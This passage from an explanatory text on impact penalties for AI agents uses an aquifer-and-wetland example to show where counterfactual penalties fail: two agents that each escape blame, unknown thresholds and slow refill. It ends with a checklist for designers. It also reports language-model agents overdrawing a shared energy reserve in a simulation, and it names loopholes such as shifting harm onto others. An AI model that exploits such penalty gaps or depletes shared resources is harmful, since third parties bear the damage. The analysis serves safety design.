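Suppose β is 20 and the rollouts are long enough to include the wetland's death. Each agent's penalty then depends on what its rollout assumes about the other agent.

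| Rule | When each agent would first pay | Total pumped | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other stops after the current step | Never | 30 | Dies |
| The other stops before the current step | At its 11th unit | 20 | Lives |
| The other carries out its whole plan | At its 6th unit | 10 | Lives |
| No penalty, but a shared limit of 20, ten units each | Not applicable | 20 | Lives |

In the first row, each agent at step 11 compares a world with 78 units left to one with 79. The wetland dies in both, because the other agent's unit for that step is enough to cross the threshold. Neither agent is ever penalized, as with the ten agents on the overloaded server.

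The second row differs only in whether the rollout includes the other agent's pumping in the current step. Without that pumping, the comparison at step 11 is between 79 and 80, so both agents would incur β, and both stop at ten. A programmer could easily make this choice without noticing that the wetland depends on it.

The failure in the first row also depends partly on the exact safe margin. If the aquifer could safely lose 21 units instead of 20, withholding either agent's 11th unit would keep the total within the limit, so both agents would stop. With two agents pumping in step, half of all possible safe margins lead to the failure. With ten agents, nine out of ten do, because an agent is penalized only if exactly nine safe units remain when all ten try to take one. Tests with two agents could therefore make the method look much safer than it would be with ten.

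In the third row, each agent expects the other to take 15 units, which leaves five for itself. Both stop at five because a sixth unit would bring the expected total to 21, so half of the safe margin goes unused. This forecast also needs a rollout of 19 steps, nearly twice as many as for one agent. If one agent stops after six units and the other continues, storage falls below 80 only at step 15, and the wetland dies at step 25.

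Each agent might correct its forecast once it notices that the other has stopped pumping. But if each then assumes that the other won't resume, both start pumping again under the assumption in the first row, and the wetland dies.

An experiment with two real robots also suggests that assessing each agent's acts separately can fail. Rustagi and Saisubramanian gave the robots delivery tasks on a map where they could not avoid every side effect. Robots that ignored side effects had a harmful encounter rate of 40 percent. A penalty based on the difference each robot made, with the other's behavior held fixed, reduced the rate only to 39 percent. Their own method reduced it to 10 percent by having a central program evaluate the joint harm before dividing the blame between the robots.

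The shared limit works only if somebody enforces it. If one agent stops at 10 units and the other ignores the limit and takes 15, the total is 25 and the wetland dies. The careful agent has then given up five units for nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which respect a shared resource lose out to those that don't, and concludes that a shared governance framework has to enforce the controls. For this aquifer, the enforcement could be a valve that closes after each agent's tenth unit.

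### An unknown threshold

The limit of 20 works because the designers know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose instead that any unit from the 11th to the 30th is equally likely to be the one that dooms the wetland. One agent has to choose its total before it starts, so it can't adjust after seeing what happens.

The first ten units are safe. Each unit after that adds 5 percentage points of risk, so with a long, undiscounted rollout it adds β/20 to the agent's penalty. This increase is again constant, so the agent pumps everything if β is below 20 and stops at ten units if β is above 20.

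A limit can still produce an amount in between, but a limit of 20 now carries a 50 percent chance of killing the wetland. People have to decide what chance is acceptable, because it can't be derived mathematically. If they accept 10 percent, the limit should be 12, an amount the agent would not choose under any value of β.

Uncertainty about the threshold helps in one respect. When two agents cross a known threshold together, each agent's own unit may make no difference given the other's. If the threshold is unknown, each agent's unit, from its sixth on, adds 5 percentage points of risk even when its rollout includes the other's unit for that step. Each agent therefore receives a penalty of β/20 for each of those units, and the two penalties together match the risk they create. If β is above 20, both agents stop at five units, before there is any risk. This works only if the simulator represents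 the uncertainty accurately. Replacing it with a single best guess of 20 safe units would bring back the original failure.

An agent can't safely find the threshold by watching the wetland. If the 15th unit is fatal, the wetland dies at step 25, and an agent that kept pumping has taken about ten more units by then. Monitoring can be even less informative for real aquifers. The Groundwater Project's *5.4 Estimating the Magnitude and Timing of Streamflow Depletion* (2020) describes a model of an aquifer in northeastern Arizona with 51 years of pumping followed by 50 years without any. In the model, the loss of streamflow was undetectable for the first few years and kept growing for decades after pumping stopped.

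### Slow refill

If the threshold is again known and the aquifer regains 0.2 units at the end of each step, one agent pumping every step lowers storage by a net 0.8 units per step. Storage reaches 80 after 25 steps, and the 26th unit pumped kills the wetland.

A careful agent can wait four steps for the water to recover and take one more unit at step 30, for a total of 26. Pumping without a break still earns 30, which is only 4 more, so β has to exceed 4 instead of 10. A fixed limit of 20 is safe but leaves six units unused. A rule that storage must never end a step below 80 lets the agent take all 26, so it seems better to define the limit by the state of the aquifer than by the amount pumped.

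The two-agent failure still occurs. Storage is 80.2 after step 11. At step 12, each agent compares storage of 78.4 if it pumps with 79.4 if it doesn't. The wetland dies in both cases, so neither agent incurs a penalty.

| Conclusion from the original case | Unknown threshold | Slow refill |
|---|---|---|
| Without rollouts the agent pays nothing | Survives | Survives |
| β must exceed 10 | Changes to 20 | Changes to 4 |
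| A constant price on water gives all or nothing | Survives | Survives |
| A limit of 20 uses the whole safe margin | Fails, with a 50% risk of death | Safe, but six units go unused |
| Two agents that assume the other stops after this step pay nothing | Fails, because both pay for the added risk | Survives |

If the refill in this example had been feeding the wetland, an agent that pumped only 0.2 units per step could still dry the wetland out. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Understanding and Managing the Effects of Groundwater Pumping on Streamflow* (2013) lists as a misconception the idea that pumping is safe whenever it stays below the average rate of recharge. Water that enters an aquifer usually leaves it somewhere, often into a stream. Recovery can also take much longer than the pumping did.

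AI agents built on language models have faced a similar problem in a simulation. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve that refilled gradually, and told each to keep its own electricity running. The agents had no impact penalty and could not communicate. Models from all three families tested (GPT, Gemini and Grok) preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest possible refill rate, and overdrew it when demand was higher. With demand 20 percent above that rate, within five to seven rounds the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest.

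Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they had discounted the future at γ = 0.95. The models acted as if they discounted later rounds more heavily. By contrast, in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money near its capacity over 12 rounds. When some agents had more power than others, the pool collapsed sooner and more often. Neither experiment tested a penalty, so they show how agents may behave without one but not how well one would restrain them.

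### A checklist for designers

The warning signs below come from the aquifer example and the examples before it. Designers can look for most of them in a simulation before the agent acts in the real world.

| Design choice | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What to protect | The penalty is the same for a harmless unit of water and for the one that kills the wetland |
| Baseline | Once harm is on its way, the agent gains nothing by preventing it, or it gains by undoing its own work |
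| Horizon | A longer rollout reveals a penalty that a shorter one missed |
| Discounting | β has to rise sharply when the same harm arrives later |
| Effects through others | The penalty falls when the agent gets another program or person to do the harmful part |
| Adding up | Every agent's penalty is near zero while the total damage keeps growing |
| Penalty strength or limit | A small change in β moves the agent from doing nothing to doing everything |
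| Threshold | Nobody can say what risk remains at the chosen limit |
| Checking afterward | Monitoring ends when the job ends, before the slowest harm could appear |
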